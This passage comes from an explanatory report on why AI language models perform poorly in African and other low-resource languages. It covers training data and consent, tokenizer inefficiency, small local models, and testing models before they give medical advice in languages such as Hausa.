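| Diagnosis | Remedy | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not learned the language | More and better text | Speakers, publishers, governments and developers |
| The tokenizer splits the language badly | A new tokenizer | Developers of the model |
| The model has the knowledge but misreads the question | Translation at run time, or better alignment | Companies that build products, or developers of the model |
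| The model gives answers that are wrong locally | Local text and local tests | Speakers, local experts and developers |

Kang and colleagues closed most of a small model's gap in Swahili mathematics by having GPT-4.1 translate the questions, so Misra and colleagues go too far in calling better training data "the only solution". But GPT-4.1 could translate them only because it had learned Swahili from text, so someone has to collect the data for at least one model.

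Much of this data would have to come from identifiable people and organizations, such as broadcasters, schools and volunteer translators. Developers can therefore ask them for consent and agree on payment and permitted uses, which is hardly possible with billions of web pages. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, already supplies translated and labelled text, including news translations that Somide used. A community that controls its text could also refuse some uses, even if a model would then serve its language less well.

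Speakers can do little about tokenizers, because developers fix the vocabulary before they train a model, but developers can improve it. Amharic needs 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokenizer, and 2.5 times as many with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4. N'Ko still needs 8.7 times as many. Providers could also charge less per token in languages that need more tokens, which would equalize prices but not delays or the usable context window.

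In its blog post *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, the World Bank recommends that developing countries adapt small, affordable models to local languages instead of building the most advanced ones. Small models can run without an internet connection, and Somide notes that African companies increasingly want to keep data on their own machines. But five such models failed the Hausa health questions. Developers had adapted two of them for medicine, which suggests that adapting a model to a subject in English is no substitute for adapting it to the language.

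Whatever causes the errors, they need to be found before they reach patients. Oladimeji and colleagues argue for testing the model people will use in the language they will use, and against relying on small models for medical advice in languages in which they haven't been tested. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) discusses which African languages future safety tests should include first. Developers are in the best position to pay for these tests, but they need speakers of the languages to write the questions and judge the answers.
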